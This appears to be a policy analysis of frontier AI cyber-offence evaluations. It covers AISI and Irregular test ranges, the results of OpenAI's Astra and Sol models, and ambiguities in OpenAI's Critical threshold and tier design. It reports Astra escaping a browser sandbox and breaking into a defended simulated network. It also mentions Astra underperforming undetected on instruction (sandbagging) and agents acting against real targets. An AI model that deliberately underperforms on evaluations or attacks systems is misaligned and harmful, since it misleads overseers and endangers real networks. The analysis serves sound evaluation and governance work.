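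After the earlier failure on Cooling Tower, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If a developer had used the Cooling Tower failure to argue that the model lacked the ability, an update of the same model would have invalidated the argument. The earlier failure may also have been partly due to luck, since ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

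Success on these ranges doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended network. The ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

AISI tried to test something closer to that with Zero Energy. Its network has separate domains for office computing, management and research. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated software protects individual machines. Both Astra models still got in. According to AISI, they did so by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

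Zero Energy gives much better evidence about defended networks than The Last Ones did, but its defences were incomplete. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and that the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy also lacked active monitoring and real-time incident response, although AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with both.

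Astra's results also show how much a negative finding depends on who is testing. In September, Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. In one challenge, Astra ran its own code through the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. In OpenAI's browser test, published the same month, Astra escaped the sandbox. Three months later, AISI reported the Zero Energy results.

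Irregular probably described what it saw accurately, and Zero Energy may not count as "fully hardened", given the missing protections and the models' head start. But a developer that took Irregular's finding as an upper bound on Astra's ability would have been wrong about browsers within days.

### What makes a failure informative

A failure is stronger evidence of inability when a larger token budget no longer improves the result. If a model never completes a task, its success rate is zero at every budget, which proves nothing, so testers should look at partial progress instead. A model that reaches step 12 of 32 with 10 million tokens and is still at step 12 with 100 million has probably met something it can't do with those tools. Many models before November 2025 showed this plateau, and their failures were better evidence of inability than Mythos Preview's are. But a plateau with one set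 of tools may not hold with another, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows.

A failed test also doesn't show that a model lacks the ability if the model refused the task or deliberately underperformed. Testers can largely rule out refusals by switching off a model's safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. The report gives no sign that Astra did so uninstructed, but the result means that testers can't rely on monitoring alone to rule out deliberate underperformance.

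Using several independent testers would make the result depend less on any one team's choice of tools. Suppose each team has a 50% chance of bringing out the ability in a model that has it. One team's failure then leaves the developer's estimate that the model has the ability at 18%, as in the table. Failures by four teams would lower it to about 3%, provided the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If they all use similar scaffolding and stop after similar budgets, they will tend to miss the same things, and the fourth failure will add much less evidence than the first.

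They may also work under the same safety restrictions. AISI used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because real attackers have it. After the July runs in which agents acted against real targets, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that it introduced before resuming most of its work. These were clearly necessary. But a model that fails without the internet might succeed with it, so safer testing can make a negative finding weaker. (This isn't always so, since the Astra models solved Zero Energy with no internet access at all.)

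Finally, failing a task is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if someone knows the task is possible. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main hacking suite, but it has only a few such timings for the six longest tasks, where failures would be most informative. Possibility is harder to establish for realistic tasks. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, so if Sol had been the only model tested, its failures might have meant that there was no practical way in. Astra's success showed that there was one, which made Sol's failures more informative. When the strongest model fails a task, there is no stronger model to show that the task is possible, so human experts need to attempt the hardest tasks. Nobody has yet confirmed that Irregular's seven Elite challenges, which Astra failed, are possible.

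By these standards, Sol's result on Zero Energy is fairly good evidence of inability. But the result comes from a single tester, and AISI's remark about time and tokens suggests that Sol may not have reached a plateau. The claim that Sol is a weaker attacker than Astra is easier to defend than the claim that Sol could never have got in.

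## What counts as reaching the top tier, and what follows when it is reached

Better tests could settle what Sol and Astra can do, but not whether those abilities put a model in OpenAI's Critical tier. That also depends on what words like "hardened" and "many" mean, so two experts could agree on every detail of an attack and still disagree about the tier.

### Six phrases in the Critical definition

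A model is Critical if it can either develop zero-day exploits by itself or carry out whole attacks of a new kind. Six phrases in these two conditions each have at least two reasonable readings. "Novel" appears only in the second condition, while the other five appear in the first, and one of those five, "hardened", appears in both.

| Phrase | Looser reading, and the evidence it needs | Stricter reading, and the evidence it needs |
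|---|---|---|
| "All severity levels" | The model can exploit even the worst flaws: one working exploit of the gravest kind | The model can exploit flaws of every grade: successes in each band of a published severity scale |
| "Many" | The model's skill carries over to many products: a few successes on very difficult targets | The model has actually broken many products: a long list of successes on different kinds of software |
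| "Hardened" | Fully patched, with the defences its makers normally ship: an exploit against the current public release | Every available protection switched on, with people watching for intruders: an attack on a system that independent experts have set up |
| "Critical systems" | Software on which a great many machines depend: an exploit against a browser or kernel | Whole installations that provide essential services: an attack on a realistic copy of, say, a power station's network |
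| "Without human intervention" | Nobody helps with the attack itself: logs showing that people only set goals and checked results | Nobody does anything after the first instruction: an unattended run from start to finish |
| "Novel" | A route that nobody gave the model: success on a network without a planted route | A method that nobody has used before: a search by specialists through known attacks |

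Each of the five phrases in the first condition can be read in two ways, so the condition has 32 possible meanings. Astra satisfies only some of them, and no further test of Astra would show which one OpenAI intended.

"Hardened" matters most, because a model has to beat hardened targets to meet either condition. Several companies use this word or a similar one, but the Frontier Model Forum found "limited consensus on what constitutes a security 'best practice'". Meta's January 2026 threshold was unusual in giving examples, namely full patching and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Those protect a company network and don't help anyone decide whether a browser is hardened. The standard will also rise over time. If software makers use models like Astra to find and fix flaws in their products, a hardened browser in 2027 will be harder to break than one in 2026,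 and a model could drop out of the tier without changing.

Severity looks easier to judge, since the industry already has a scale for it. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10, and those scoring 9.0 or above are critical. A kernel flaw that gives an ordinary user full control usually scores a little below that, because the attacker needs access to the machine first, so OpenAI's kernel exploit may not count as critical. A better example comes from Irregular's tests, where Astra found a flaw in a widely used cloud database that, according to OpenAI, let someone read and change arbitrary data without logging in. Irregular also describes a milder phone flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages alter or delete them. These two cases cover much of the scale, but only if the database and the phone also count as hardened.

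The requirement "without human intervention" probably distinguishes Astra from earlier models more than any other. Astra's kernel exploit seems to meet even the stricter reading of that phrase, but its browser exploit meets only the looser one, because OpenAI's experts told Astra to move on to the official release.

On 10 August, three days after saying it could not rule out Critical for Astra, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a security model from the same family as Sol, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, which an attacker could chain to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. They also found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used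 database and a kernel. OpenAI nevertheless repeated that Sol was below Critical.

V8 has its own inner sandbox, and this account does not make clear whether the researchers got past that or the browser's outer barrier. If they got past the outer one, an expert working with GPT-5.6-Cyber could already do much of what Astra later did alone. The list of products is also more varied than the two that OpenAI describes for Astra, so on a simple count GPT-5.6-Cyber fits the word "many" better. This evidence suggests that the older models stayed below Critical mainly because they needed a skilled partner.

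That threshold makes sense if the main worry is how many people could carry out an attack, but less so if the worry is what a state could do, because states have plenty of skilled partners. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

OpenAI lists "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws among its examples for Tier 2, so "novel" in Tier 3 presumably means something more, such as a new plan for a whole attack rather than a new technique within one. Astra's success on Zero Energy fits the looser reading, because the AI Security Institute planted no route there. The stricter reading may be impossible to apply, because many of the most advanced attacks are secret, so nobody could check a model's method against all of them.

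OpenAI could remove most of this ambiguity without moving the threshold. Before testing the next model, it could define "many" as working exploits against the current public releases of at least three of five specified products, each from a different category, within 48 hours and without expert help. People would argue about the numbers, but they could agree on whether a model had met them.

### Whether OpenAI and Irregular disagree about Astra

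OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Meeting either of the threshold's two conditions is enough, but both require the ability to break hardened targets. The two conclusions would therefore conflict if Irregular had meant that Astra can't break any hardened target.

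But Irregular was describing its own results, which would contradict OpenAI's only if both had tested the same kind of target with the same protections. For browsers, they didn't. Irregular switched off the sandbox in its browser challenge and notes that a complete attack would also have had to escape it. OpenAI left the sandbox on and reports that Astra escaped it, with the finished exploit running commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened an HTML file. OpenAI therefore has evidence about a step that Irregular's challenge left out. Astra also had web access in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's.

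OpenAI and Irregular may even have meant roughly the same thing by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", but it evidently requires more than current patches, since it excludes the latest release of a widely deployed database and an up-to-date phone, both of which Astra broke into. OpenAI seems to agree, since it placed Sol below Critical even though Sol had exploited unknown flaws in a database server and in fully updated phones during Irregular's earlier tests. OpenAI may instead have decided that Sol's targets were too few or the flaws it exploited too minor. If both organisations would count a browser with its normal defences as hardened, their findings differ only because they chose different targets.

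They could still disagree about how often Astra succeeds. Astra broke none of Irregular's fully hardened targets, while OpenAI describes two successes and doesn't say how many targets it tried. Astra might be able to break some hardened systems after a day or two of work and fail on most others. Whether that counts as "many" again depends on what the word means.

The second condition avoids this problem because it doesn't mention "many", "critical systems" or severity, but OpenAI would have to show that an attack was novel and ran from end to end. The browser exploit doesn't clearly fit, since it stopped at one computer. OpenAI's plain-language summary of its decision follows the first condition, so the meaning of "many" still matters.

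The Critical designation looks right if "hardened" means software as its makers ship it to the public. That is a reasonable standard for choosing safeguards because it describes what most attackers will face. The published evidence would not be enough to place Astra in the tier under the strictest readings in the table.

### No cyber tier above Critical

OpenAI's decision also affects its position under the EU Code. If Astra is Critical, it has also reached Tier 3, which is worded the same way as Critical and is the highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework therefore no longer has the unreached cyber tier that Measure 4.1 requires. Astra's successors don't change this, since OpenAI placed the GPT-6.2 models in Critical as well.

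There is no public record of OpenAI adding a tier or revising either of its frameworks since then. The latest published Preparedness Framework is from April 2025, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* is from May 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, mentions work on a framework for the safety documentation the company thinks developers should need before continuing a training run, but this isn't obviously a plan for new cyber tiers.

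OpenAI could revise its governance framework soon. It has committed to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months, counting from when the Californian law and the EU Code took effect. The Californian law took effect in January 2026, so an assessment should be due by January 2027. OpenAI has also promised to draw up a remediation plan if it finds that it isn't following the Code. It must publish material changes within 30 days, so a tier added before early November 2026 should already be public, but a more recent one might not be.

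None of this proves that OpenAI is in breach, because its full framework could contain a fourth tier. OpenAI describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU. Under the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, signatories notify the AI Office of their framework and report to it on each model, but they have to publish summaries only where necessary. The AI Office could therefore have objected to the missing tier, or accepted a new one, without outsiders knowing.

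The gap matters even if regulators never act on it. OpenAI's next two models will probably be Critical too, and the published framework has no further point at which greater hacking ability would require OpenAI to reconsider its safeguards. Yet two Critical models could differ more in that ability than Sol and Astra do.

### Three ways to define another tier

The obvious remedy is a new tier above Critical. It could begin when a model can break into a network that a professional security team is actively defending, take what the attacker wants and leave unnoticed. Astra's weak evasion scores suggest that it may not have reached such a tier, but nobody has a good test for this ability yet. The AI Security Institute's hardest range had no active defenders, and Irregular's Elite band has only seven challenges, which may not all be solvable.

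A careful definition would make the tier easier to test. If the tier required a model to succeed in at least half of its attempts on a specified type of network, five failures in a row would rule it out with 95% confidence, because a model at the threshold would fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). This assumes independent attempts and good elicitation. Such a definition would also leave a lot of danger below the threshold, since a 10% success rate would be enough for an attacker with a hundred possible victims.

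A tier above Critical would also need its own safeguards, and it's hard to say what they would be. OpenAI must already halt development at Critical, under its framework, until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, describes the top of the older scale as the point where a developer should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. If the top tier was meant as a stopping point, adding another above it would imply that OpenAI expects to continue past that point.

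The second option is to define tiers by harm or scale instead of by skill. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories based on expected harm, such as a given percentage chance of a given amount of damage. They think this could suit hacking better than most AI risks because cybersecurity has long experience of managing risk and existing channels for reporting attacks. They also expect AI to exploit weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms should give warning of larger ones. A harm scale also has no natural top, so OpenAI could always add a tier above those its models had reached, such as one for incidents costing $10 billion and then another for $100 billion.

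Risk estimates can be too uncertain to show whether a tier has been reached. Suppose a tier begins at a 5% yearly chance that a model contributes to an attack costing more than $10 billion. A developer's best estimate is 1%, but it considers anything from 0.1% to 10% plausible. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the range extends above it, so a developer that applied a generous safety margin would have to treat the tier as reached. Caputo and colleagues accept that some estimates are too uncertain to use, and recommend defining tiers by scenarios in those cases, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower ones. A top tier defined this way would not be reached until the disaster had happened, which is too late to be useful.

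A tier defined purely by harm would also not satisfy the EU Code. Measure 4.1 requires tiers based on capabilities and allows risk estimates only as an addition. Harm also depends on safeguards, so a developer could bring a model back under the line by improving its filters. It makes sense to count safeguards when deciding on a release, but the tier would then no longer show how capable the model is.

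The third option, which would be the quickest, is to divide Critical itself. OpenAI could separate the two conditions, so that zero-day exploits alone would put a model in one tier and whole attacks on hardened networks would put it in the next. OpenAI used a finer scale in its first Preparedness Framework, which had four levels, but the 2025 version kept only the top two. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* defends the lower levels because they made it easier to think about how capable different models were, even though they triggered no restrictions. The same argument applies at the top of the scale now that several models are there.

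But narrow tiers need precise tests, and saturated tests are no longer precise. The split also might not last long, because Astra's results on Zero Energy suggest that it may already have reached the second of the two tiers, at least on a loose reading of "hardened". And a developer that draws a new line after seeing its model's results can always put it just above them. The tier would then be unreached because of where the developer drew the line, and outsiders would lose the benefit of a limit the company set in advance.

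Dividing the tier still seems the best short-term choice, provided that OpenAI sets the new threshold before testing its next model and attaches an extra safeguard to it. For example, OpenAI could withhold any model that reliably breaks into hardened networks from the general public, even if the model has filters. A tier based on active defenders would be better, but someone must first build the range needed to test for it.
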